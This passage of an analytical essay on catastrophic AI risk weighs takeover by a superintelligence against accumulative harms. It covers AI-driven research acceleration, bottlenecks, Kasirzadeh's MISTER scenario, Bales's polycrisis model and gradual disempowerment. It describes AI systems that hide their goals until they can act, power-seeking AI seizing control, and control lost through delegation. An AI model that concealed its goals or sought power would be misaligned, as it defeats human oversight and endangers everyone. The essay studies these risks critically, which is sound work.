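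The formula also has no term like the lake's removal of phosphorus, so it has no stable state to lose and no threshold like a lake's. Bostrom marked a "crossover", where the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does, but growth passes smoothly through that point. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor comes closer to describing a threshold. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, less than one more, and grows if it causes more than one. Similarly, one self-improvement might lead to less than one further improvement of equal size (a loop gain below 1) or to more than one (a loop gain above 1). Researchers could at least try to measure this gain.

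### How much AI speeds up AI research

Part of the loop already exists. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of its research in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic published the estimate alongside *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate computing power.

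Anthropic made the estimate from ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. A model may overrate how much a similar model contributed. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, and the trend is very steep. But Claude's share of the work is different from the gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger.

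Better evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

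The doubling is far from certain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgment METR based on it.

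Anthropic's own experiments suggest that AI can help with some AI research tasks. At each release, researchers give Claude code that trains a small model and ask it to make the code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, AI agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week. The agents used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

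People are still better than AI at choosing what to work on, though their lead may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to what the researcher did 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because the test used only moments when the researcher's choice could be improved on, it is better for measuring progress between models than for comparing them with people.

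Staff opinions are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing, and its treatment of a missing answer as a "no".

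Even if the pace of research has doubled, we can't infer the gain of the loop from that alone. AI might double the speed of research once and then add little more, or each better model might add more than the last. To find out which, researchers would need to measure both AI's contribution at several levels of capability and how much a given amount of extra research improves the next model.

### Bottlenecks

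The main objection to runaway growth is that faster thinking does not produce chips, electricity or experimental results. The more AI speeds up the thinking, the larger the share of the remaining time that goes to things it cannot speed up, so each gain in intelligence helps less. If a tenth of the work cannot go faster, research as a whole can never go more than ten times as fast. In systems terms, these bottlenecks act as balancing feedback. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, the expansion of power grids and human review of AI-written code among the possible limits.

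Luuk makes the objection precise by modelling research as a choice of hypotheses to test. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are good, the chance of success is β + (1 − β)r. Intelligence raises β but doesn't shorten the tests. A system with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, and only 4.8 times as fast if a tenth of the hypotheses are good. In the simulations, even a system that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one, because physical tests took 100 times as long. When some steps required authorization, the advantage of the β = 0.9 system in the digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

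The ceiling arises because Luuk built the model so that a more intelligent system cannot invent a quicker test or learn more from each result, though good scientists do both. The model is more convincing about delays that intelligence cannot remove, such as waiting for a cell culture to grow or for someone with authority to approve a step.

Defenders of fast growth have several replies. Luuk accepts that these bottlenecks are weaker for purely digital work, and much of AI research is digital, though its experiments still need scarce chips. A system could also cause a catastrophe without inventing anything, if an existing technology were capable of it and only a narrow barrier protected that technology. Anthropic responds to the worry about research judgment by arguing that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. METR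 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Bottlenecks are therefore strong evidence against a takeover within days, and much weaker evidence against one that takes a year or two. But if growth is slower, a three-month lead matters less, rivals stay closer, and people have more time to catch a system that makes mistakes. This makes the decisive argument somewhat weaker, even if AI research keeps accelerating.

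### The five-item test

The decisive view does best on the fourth item of the test, a reason why there would be no return. If everyone is dead, nobody can rebuild. If people survive but a superintelligent system is in control, it would have reasons to prevent them from regaining power.

The other items are less complete. The view's state variables are the system's capability and its lead over everyone who might oppose it. Benchmarks roughly measure capability, but there is no scale for the lead, so nobody can give even a range for the threshold at which all opposition fails. It is clear enough which links are positive and which are negative. METR's estimate gives a rough first size for AI's effect on research, but nobody has published measurements of the bottlenecks that work against it.

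If AI led nearly all the research at several developers for a few years and progress still did not speed up, that would count against the claim about growth, because the loop would be too weak to produce a decisive lead. The claim about concealment is much harder to check, because a long record of good behaviour fits both a safe system and one that is hiding its goals until it can act on them. Researchers would need evidence from inside the models, or experiments in which one team trains a model to hide a goal and a second team tries to find the goal without being told what it is.

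## The case for the accumulative view

On the accumulative view, companies, governments and criminals use ordinary AI systems for their own purposes, and the harms add up even without a superintelligence or an AI with a hidden goal. The danger would therefore remain even if AI never became much more capable than people. Vredenburgh made this point against Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose model includes a technical plateau, a lasting limit on how capable AI can become, among the ways humanity might survive. A plateau would prevent a takeover by a superintelligence, but it would not prevent harm from the weaker systems that banks, ministries and armies already use.

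Kasirzadeh's formal statement of the hypothesis is a single sentence that combines four claims:

1. AI causes a series of disruptions, each of limited severity.
2. Together they gradually weaken society's resilience.
3. A triggering event then causes a collapse.
4. Society cannot recover from the collapse.

Any of these could be false even if the ones before it are true. Fake videos might cause repeated scandals without weakening society, because people got better at recognizing them. Or AI might weaken society for decades without a large enough shock arriving.

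Kasirzadeh limits the hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks, so it does not imply that every biased hiring program brings civilization closer to collapse. But she offers no way to tell which risks are critically significant, and lists better methods for this among her open questions. Without a test, the qualification risks being circular, because a defender could always say that any harm society survived had not been significant enough.

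Kasirzadeh distinguishes four things that people mean by "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Her argument is mainly about causes, and she leaves the probabilities to separate research. If the argument succeeds, it establishes that a route to catastrophe exists, but not how likely society is to take it.

Other researchers soon adopted the label, though not always in the same sense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) credits Kasirzadeh with introducing the hypothesis. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for the effects of repeated interactions between a user and an AI system, and treats existential threats as a separate subject. Evidence of accumulation in this narrower sense, such as a chatbot slowly changing somebody's opinions, would do very little to show whether civilization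 could collapse.

### From a disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh divides the route to catastrophe into four stages. The first is a perturbation, in which AI disturbs one part of society. Suppose fabricated videos spread widely during an election and half the country rejects the result. The second is network propagation, in which the disturbance reaches other parts of society that depend on the first. The new government might struggle to collect taxes or borrow money. In the third stage, the effects compound, with each making the others worse, or cascade, with one failure setting off another. The fourth is a catastrophic transition, in which the whole system moves into a much worse state and stays there.

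Compounding and cascading are different processes. Compounding can take decades and might look like ordinary decline, while a cascade through a power grid can be over in minutes. The accumulative hypothesis needs compounding to weaken society and then a cascade to make it collapse, but evidence for one process is not evidence for the other. A country could decline steadily for fifty years and still have power stations and banks that fail one at a time rather than in a cascade.

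The catastrophic transition is the hardest stage to define. Catastrophe theory, developed by the mathematician René Thom, classifies the ways a smooth change in conditions can produce a sudden jump. The simplest type is the fold, which describes how a lake turns green. Kasirzadeh mentions the theory in a footnote but does not use it, which is understandable because it needs equations and nobody has written convincing ones for a civilization. But without that theory or a substitute, "catastrophic transition" means little more than that things suddenly get much worse and do not get better.

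The network consists of large systems such as the economy, politics and the military. Kasirzadeh thinks mapping every connection between them is infeasible and concentrates on showing that influence runs both ways. Investors and companies decide which AI systems to build, and those systems change how markets work. Governments fund and regulate AI, while political campaigns use it to target voters and security services use it to watch them. Armed forces adopt AI for its strategic value, which attracts more money for research.

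Two-way influence can create a feedback loop, which may be reinforcing or balancing. One of Kasirzadeh's examples connects surveillance with resistance to it. The loop is reinforcing if protests lead a government to watch people more closely and closer watching leads to more protests. It is balancing if the protests persuade courts or voters to restrict surveillance. Which loop a country gets depends largely on its courts, elections and police, so nobody can predict it from the technology alone.

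### How the route differs from a takeover

Kasirzadeh contrasts the two routes in three respects:

| | Decisive route | Accumulative route |
|---|---|---|
| Where the damage starts | One superintelligent system affects the whole world quickly | Many AI systems do local damage, which adds up over time |
| What the AI can reach | Every important part of society's infrastructure | Some critical parts but not others |
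| Which way feedback runs | Outward from the superintelligence, with no effective resistance | In many directions among AI systems, markets, governments and the public |

AI's limited reach on the accumulative route makes the starting assumptions more believable, but it also makes a global collapse harder to explain. In the chain of lakes, the cascade stopped at a lake with enough spare capacity, and a poorly connected world would have many such stopping points. Kasirzadeh's description of the modern world as tightly interconnected can be reconciled with AI's limited reach if the two refer to different connections. AI might directly control only some power grids and trading systems, but when those failed, the damage could spread through trade, credit and fuel supplies, which connected countries long before AI.

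Feedback that runs in many directions poses a similar problem for the argument, because some of it should counteract the damage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh uses only feedback that makes the risks worse. This is true of Kasirzadeh's scenario but less true of her whole paper. In a footnote, she mentions a critical threshold at which balancing feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process", so she assumes that such feedback contains the process until then. She does not explain what that feedback is or how strong it is.

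### The MISTER scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined collapse in 2040 (2035 in an earlier version of the paper). The scenario combines problems she abbreviates as MISTER: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. She calls the combination a "perfect storm", meaning that people could have managed any one of these problems by itself.

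Most of the story describes the slow erosion, which involves more than fake news videos and propaganda. The fakes also imitate friends and relatives, so people lose private ways to check facts without relying on newspapers or officials. Cyberattacks grow more ambitious, and AI reduces the expertise needed to misuse biology.

Surveillance meanwhile spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships. People begin to censor themselves because somebody might be watching, so governments can silence them without threatening them. Trust in institutions falls. Kasirzadeh lists rights infringement as a separate part of the scenario, but it overlaps heavily with surveillance, and she puts the two in the same category in her catalogue of social risks.

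By 2040 in the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies adopted AI too quickly for workers to retrain, and few of the promised new jobs appeared because AI systems took over their own maintenance and improvement. Job losses this large don't fit a story about small disruptions. US unemployment peaked at about 25 percent in the Great Depression. If 40 percent of jobs disappeared and few replaced them, that alone could be the worst economic shock in modern history. A collapse that followed it would not be evidence that modest harms are enough to cause one.

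A cyberattack on power grids on three continents triggers the collapse and leaves billions of people without electricity. It is the culmination of attacks that had been growing for years. Insecurity makes a large shock like this more likely, whereas lost trust reduces the size of the shock that society can absorb. A government could reduce the danger by hardening the grid or restoring trust, even if it did only one.

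Kasirzadeh writes in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. But the blackout in her scenario would be a disaster even in a healthy society, and many people would die in hospitals and cold houses. The accumulative hypothesis adds something only if a healthy society would recover from the attack and the weakened one would not. Kasirzadeh asserts this difference in the scenario, and the events after the blackout are supposed to explain it.

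In the scenario, the blackout leads to market crashes, riots and wars partly because AI-driven manipulation has already made markets unstable and years of disinformation have left people too divided and suspicious to cooperate with attempts to restore order. Small errors in AI systems, which did little harm in normal times, become serious as markets swing and regulations change, and the failures spread to health care and communications. While governments are busy at home, some states and armed groups attack others out of desperation or opportunism. The biological threats from earlier in the scenario play no role in these events.

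The growth of small errors is the most interesting step, because it gives AI a part in the collapse itself as well as in the years before it. Engineers could also study it now, by measuring how much worse AI systems that work well in calm conditions perform when prices, demand or rules change suddenly. Distrust is much harder to study this way, since people sometimes cooperate after a disaster with neighbours and officials they did not trust before.

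The MISTER scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and a "potential for irreversible collapse", which falls short of an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh does address the objection that past societies recovered from collapse, arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She also mentions a weaker version of the view, accumulative catastrophic risk, which does not require the damage to be permanent. The scenario illustrates that version considerably better.

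### Financial crises as a model

Vredenburgh suggests a real example of the same pattern. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept withstanding shocks and there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, the banks could no longer rescue one another. Weaknesses they all shared then allowed a triggering event to bring down the world economy, which no single bank had the power to do.

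This gives the accumulative view an explanation of why people might fail to respond, which the MISTER scenario lacks. Societies often regulate a technology after an accident. If resilience can fall for years without causing accidents, nothing prompts anyone to act until it is too late for a small correction. The explanation works less well for the harms in MISTER, since mass unemployment and constant cyberattacks would be hard to miss.

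However, a financial crisis is a poor model for how an accumulative catastrophe would end. The banking system survived the 2008 crisis largely because governments and central banks could rescue it from outside. If markets, governments and power grids all failed together, there might be no one outside to rescue them. That is a reason to expect a worse crisis, but it doesn't show that the crisis would be permanent.

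### What Kasirzadeh leaves open

Kasirzadeh acknowledges much of what is missing from her account. Her paper includes a diagram with a line for each hypothesis. The decisive line shows a sudden catastrophe, while the accumulative line zigzags as small disruptions build up, with local recoveries along the way. The curves are illustrations with no real time scale, so they don't show a date or a rate of decline.

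She also leaves the values of the critical thresholds outside the paper's scope, though a footnote describes how one might set them using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert consensus and continual monitoring, with regular updates as society changes. These are sensible ways to choose an alarm level, such as the flood height at which a town starts to evacuate. But the threshold in a lake model is a property of the lake, not a level that people choose. Experts could set an alarm level for social distrust far too high, or agree on one even if no amount of distrust would cause a collapse. Their agreement would therefore be little evidence of where a real threshold lay, or whether there was one.

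How the different loops interact is also an open question. Kasirzadeh calls it a major challenge to build dynamic models of the changing feedback and validate them against history and controlled experiments. She leaves it to later work to identify which early-warning signals might show that a threshold is near, and she calls for simulations to develop the hypothesis further. Her background is in systems engineering and operations research, and in Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight* she said her current research included "exploring when accumulating minor risks become systemic".

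*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) illustrates what a worked-out model could look like, though for a much narrower problem. It models people's capacity to adapt to new conditions, which they maintain by exploring for themselves and which declines when AI assistance replaces that exploration. Capacity z runs from 0 to 1. If AI use is below a critical level, there are two stable states, one with high capacity and one at z = 0, with an unstable level between them. Anyone who falls below the unstable level keeps losing capacity until none is left. If AI use rises above the critical level, the high state disappears, so even the most capable people eventually lose their capacity.

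The threshold in this model follows from the equations, whereas Kasirzadeh's has to come from somewhere else. The model also has a form of irreversibility, because z = 0 is still stable when AI use is low, so cutting back on AI would not by itself restore a lost capacity. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* also points out that current performance is a poor guide to how well somebody would cope with a sudden change. None of this tests the accumulative hypothesis, which involves many connected systems and a collapse of civilization. But it gives critics definite assumptions to attack, for example that a person who had lost all capacity to adapt could never relearn it from someone else.

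### Is the hypothesis too complex to use?

A critic might accept that such a route exists but object that nobody could follow the combined effects of countless AI disruptions over decades, so the hypothesis would be of little use for assessing or reducing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. The paperclip maximizer is simple and elegant, but it leaves out how AI interacts with real societies. A model that includes those interactions is more realistic and could help people find where intervention matters most.

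Much of this reply misses the objection. A realistic picture can still be useless for prediction, and including more interactions usually makes prediction harder because it adds quantities to estimate. The lake model is useful because Carpenter and colleagues left out nearly everything about the lake. To answer the critic, Kasirzadeh would need a model of two or three interacting harms that is simple enough to check.

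Vredenburgh's discussion of banks suggests a better reply. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used stress tests, in which they assume a sudden shock, such as a sharp change in an important financial variable, and work out whether banks would still meet their capital and liquidity requirements. Central banks can do this without forecasting when the shock will come or what will cause it. Governments could similarly ask how long hospitals and food suppliers would keep working if their AI systems failed during a blackout. Vredenburgh acknowledges that methods for measuring the vulnerability of whole social systems to AI need more work. For example, there is no obvious equivalent of a bank's balance sheet for public trust.

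Kasirzadeh writes in her conclusion that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the slow route less plausible than the fast one. An earlier version of the paper compared their likelihood instead. The change is an improvement because two stories can sound equally plausible at first yet have very different probabilities, and being unable to rank them is no reason to treat them as equally likely.

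The probability that all four of Kasirzadeh's claims are true depends heavily on how likely each one is. If each has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is about 41 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the decisive view also depends on a chain of uncertain steps. Kasirzadeh's conclusion is a reasonable warning against dismissing the slow route because it is less familiar. It does not support dividing money or attention equally between the two routes, although she calls for "equal attention" to the way social risks might compound.

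### Monitoring many sectors at once

Kasirzadeh proposes governance at two levels. For the decisive route, she wants central oversight of the most advanced AI development, with international monitoring, strict development protocols and coordinated emergency responses. She compares this to controls on the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. They would try to detect when the combined damage was approaching a dangerous level, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

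Regulators need to share information because harms in different sectors might combine. Suppose that responding to a major blackout requires five things, including working communications, solvent banks and a public that follows instructions, and that AI has made each 15 percent less effective. If each regulator raises an alarm only at a 20 percent loss, nobody raises one. But if the effects multiply, the response loses about 56 percent of its effectiveness (1 − 0.85⁵). If the five things can substitute for one another, the loss might be closer to 15 percent. The regulators could not tell from their own figures which case applied, so somebody would have to study how the sectors depend on one another.

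Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, worked out part of what such monitoring would involve. They grouped indicators by whether they measure a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, or its capacity to adapt over the longer term. Some of the indicators are necessarily rough. For example, they suggested estimating a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals by counting its users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

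Gandhi and colleagues tested the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks. They identified possible improvements, such as better stockpiles for health emergencies, but could not easily judge whether the country was resilient enough because they had no baseline. The framework also covers only a single point in time, and its designers warn that dependencies between the variables are hard to observe. Those dependencies are the main thing to measure for the accumulative hypothesis, so the trial is more useful for showing how difficult that is than as an early version of Kasirzadeh's network.

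Even good monitoring may not lead to action. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, describes a problem with the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle will usually permit a single new AI system, because one more system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, but it might require caution if applied to all such systems together. It does not specify whether to assess systems individually or together, so a government could approve each one in turn and end up with a total risk it would never have accepted at the start.

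The proposed shared monitoring of infrastructure, markets and disinformation would be worth having even if the full hypothesis were wrong and AI could cause only a severe but temporary crisis. However, it needs thresholds that are still missing. Without them, regulators cannot tell a dangerous level of damage from a tolerable one, and will either raise constant false alarms or warn too late. They could start with stress tests, which need only a definition of failure, and add alarm levels later if the evidence allowed.

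### The paper on the five-item test

| Item | What Kasirzadeh supplies | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | The main social systems, and a few measurable quantities such as jobs lost to automation | Measures of trust and of resilience | Partly met |
| Signs and sizes of links | The direction of many harmful links | Their sizes, and most of the balancing links | Partly met |
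| Threshold condition | The idea that balancing feedback eventually fails to contain the damage | A range for that point, or the size of shock that would be enough | Not met |
| Reason for no return | Global connections that could spread the collapse everywhere | A reason why survivors could never rebuild | Mostly not met |
| Evidence against | Nothing explicit | An observation that the hypothesis rules out | Not met |

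The accumulative view starts from unemployment, cyberattacks and distrust, which researchers already study, but it has trouble explaining why humanity would never recover. In the decisive view, a superintelligence that stays in control would explain this very well, but nobody has a scale for the lead it would need. Missing numbers are a minor fault in Kasirzadeh's paper, which is philosophical and introduces a hypothesis. The paper has a more serious gap in that it gives no reason why the damage would be permanent, and without one the catastrophe it describes is not existential.

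The zigzags in the diagram complicate the last item. If the accumulative route includes local recoveries, it is compatible with a year of rising trust or falling cybercrime as well as with a bad year. A defender would have to specify how long or how complete a recovery must be to count against the hypothesis. One possible test would compare how well societies recover from large blackouts or market crashes as they rely more on AI. If they recovered as fully as before, over many years and despite continuing AI-driven harms, that would be evidence against the claim that the harms wear down resilience. Quick recovery from small shocks would be weak evidence.

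## Other gradual accounts, and whether the two hypotheses exclude each other

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in a collapse of civilization, and its weakest point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Other writers also expect the harms of AI to build up slowly, but in most of their accounts civilization keeps running and most people lose any say in its future.

### Bales's polycrisis model

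A polycrisis is a group of crises that make one another worse. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the idea that AI could cause a fatal one into three claims:

1. HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. INTERACTION: Together these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. CATASTROPHE: The combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe, or amount to one.

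Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that the coming decades will resemble the present in three ways. No single actor dominates the world. AI speeds up social change, but AI tools and quicker institutions let people keep up. AI agents become common, but none of them pursues a goal without limit as the paperclip maximizer does. These assumptions rule out nearly everything the decisive argument depends on, so someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched can still take the model seriously.

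HARMS is the easiest of the three claims to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power, and HARMS requires only that several of these happen. But the examples are small on the scale of a civilization. The WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service, for instance, cost £92 million. The argument therefore depends on the other two claims to show how harms of this size could lead to an existential catastrophe.

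The argument for INTERACTION is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. Bales describes four ways this could happen. If AI increases inequality, more people may compete for a few elite positions, and those who fail may turn against the system and weaken the state. Repeated harms use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are. The argument about exhausted capacity is the best supported, because hospitals and emergency services can measure it. The argument about elites relies on broad theories of history that are much harder to test.

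An example shows what INTERACTION does and does not imply. Suppose cyberattacks do 100 units of damage a year. Disinformation at full strength does 20 units of damage directly and halves society's capacity to respond, which doubles the damage from cyberattacks. At half strength, it does 10 units directly and cuts capacity by a quarter.

| Strength of disinformation | Sum of the separate harms | Joint harm |
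|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 110 | 143 |
| Full | 120 | 220 |

At full strength the joint harm is nearly twice the sum of the separate harms, so INTERACTION holds. But the damage rises smoothly, and it falls back to 143 if disinformation falls back to half strength. The example has no threshold or hysteresis, so evidence that AI harms make one another worse would not be evidence of a tipping point.

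A feedback loop need not change this. Bales mentions one in which disinformation damages the economy, unemployment rises, and alienated people become more open to disinformation. If each trip around the loop adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm. If each trip adds 90 percent as much, the total is ten times the original. Both totals are finite and shrink if the original harm shrinks. Bales is rightly most worried about loops in which the added harm declines slowly or not at all, but does not estimate how fast it declines in any real case.

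Harms can also combine to less than their sum. A factory that a cyberattack has already closed loses nothing more in a blackout on the same day. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms too. Bales leaves these effects out of the model to understand the worst scenarios, and also omits AI's benefits, such as better defence against cyberattacks. In a footnote, Bales concedes that a full evaluation would have to show that the benefits do not prevent the harms. The paper therefore cannot establish that AI makes society more fragile on balance.

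Bales claims only that the model is "plausible enough to call for further reflection", and compares this to NASA studying how a space mission could fail before anyone has proved that it will. That standard is reasonable for starting research, but it is low. Many incompatible accounts of AI could meet it, and it does not help a government choose between them.

Bales describes three pathways for CATASTROPHE. The first is an extreme concentration of power, in which dictators, monopolies or a few superpowers use AI to stay in control indefinitely. The second is a loss of control through delegation, in which groups that hand decisions to AI outcompete groups that don't, until AI systems make most of the important decisions and nobody can safely stop using them. The third is a takeover by power-seeking AI, which Bales thinks would be easier in a society already weakened by the other harms.

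None of these endings is a collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes, although, according to a footnote, a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. Their permanence is easier to explain because someone or something is still in charge afterwards and can prevent a reversal. However, the model's opening assumptions no longer hold by the end, as Bales acknowledges. One of the three endings involves power-seeking AI, which will matter to readers who liked the model for doing without it.

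The early steps are also in some tension with the endings. Unrest and exhaustion are supposed to weaken states, while a lasting dictatorship needs a strong one. Bales suggests that some states might weaken while others gain strength, or that weak states might suffer coups and become strong under new rulers. Both are possible, but allowing for them makes the model compatible with almost any trend in state power.

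### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, covers the pathway through delegation much more fully. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

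If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, need less tax from their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be even less accountable, because it could also replace its officials, police and soldiers with AI.

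The comparison partly supports the argument. Norway discovered large amounts of oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

Nobody has to plan this outcome. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide immediately, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People might get richer for a long time while their influence declines, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and the process could then end in extinction.

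One objection is that people would notice and use the parts of society they still controlled to fix the others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such fixes often move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Jedlička objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when history suggests that people would organize, resist, and change the course of the technology. This criticism is somewhat unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which explains why some resistance would fail. But it shows only that remedies can backfire, and nobody has shown how often they do.

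This argument is structured very differently from MISTER, Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse. It has no trigger, and the decline in human influence needs no tipping point. If people's share of influence fell by 3 percent a year, about 22 percent of it would remain after fifty years and 5 percent after a hundred, though each year would look much like the one before. Kulveit and colleagues mention "key thresholds or tipping points" only in a list of questions for future research.

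Without a threshold, it is harder to argue that the loss would be permanent, because people could in principle reverse a smooth decline at any time. They might not, because they would need influence to regain influence, so each loss makes the next harder to undo. This reinforcing feedback could create a point of no return. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one, a "reversibility threshold" past which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would find it worthwhile. The location of that threshold is an open question, and it would move as AI improved.

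Gradual disempowerment also assumes more capable AI than MISTER does. It requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, including inventor, official and soldier. If AI stopped improving well short of that, employers and governments would still need people, and people would keep much of their leverage.

### Falling reserves

Vredenburgh stays much closer to Kasirzadeh. A simple example shows how her banks could run down their reserves without anyone reacting in time. Suppose there are ten banks, and every few years a panic makes depositors withdraw 50 units from one of them. The bank pays what it can and borrows the rest from the other nine. With reserves of 20 per bank, the system has 200 units and survives easily. It also survives at 10 per bank and at 6, so someone counting bank failures would see no sign of the decline. At 4 per bank the system has only 40 units, so the same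 panic bankrupts the first bank and leaves the others with no reserves for the next panic.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested that a serious accident might save humanity by turning the public against AI, as accidents turned people against nuclear power. Vredenburgh replies that this could work against a decisive risk but is less likely to work against some accumulative ones. If the first serious accident came after the threshold, it would be the catastrophe itself and could not serve as a warning.

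There is some warning, however. In the example, a bank in trouble borrows 30 units when reserves are at 20, and 44 when they are at 6, so a regulator who tracked loans as well as failures would see the loans growing. Vredenburgh's argument applies most strongly to a society that waits for disasters before it makes rules.

In discussing precaution, Vredenburgh points out that a regulator might approve AI systems one by one even though together they are too dangerous. She observes that this also applies to decisive risk. Developers approach superintelligence through a long series of slightly better systems, each of which adds little to the probability of a takeover.

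In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this is a serious political difficulty but deny that it defeats the precautionary principle itself. Deploying AI this year makes further deployment next year more likely, because businesses and governments come to depend on it. A careful regulator would count that later risk against the present decision. Also, if the total risk keeps rising, it must eventually exceed the regulator's limit, even if nobody can identify the exact moment. This is a good answer in theory, but a regulator who can't tell when the risk passes the limit will still be tempted to approve one more system.

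### Four questions inside one distinction

Writers who adopted Kasirzadeh's terms distinguish decisive from accumulative risks in different ways. Vredenburgh calls a risk decisive if some agent, or a group acting together, has central control over the means of destruction, as in nuclear war. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead define a decisive risk as one that "triggers all at once" and an accumulative risk as one that builds up. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists decisive and accumulative risks as two kinds of systemic risk, and puts the treacherous turn in a separate category for misaligned AI.

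These are different distinctions. An AI system that spent decades quietly gaining power and then killed everyone in a day would be accumulative for Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who give nearly this example, but decisive for most other people. It is clearer to ask four separate questions: does the danger come from one source or many, does it develop quickly or slowly, does the ending need a trigger, and is the ending a collapse or a loss of control? Chin (2025) takes a similar approach in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether it comes from one agent or several.

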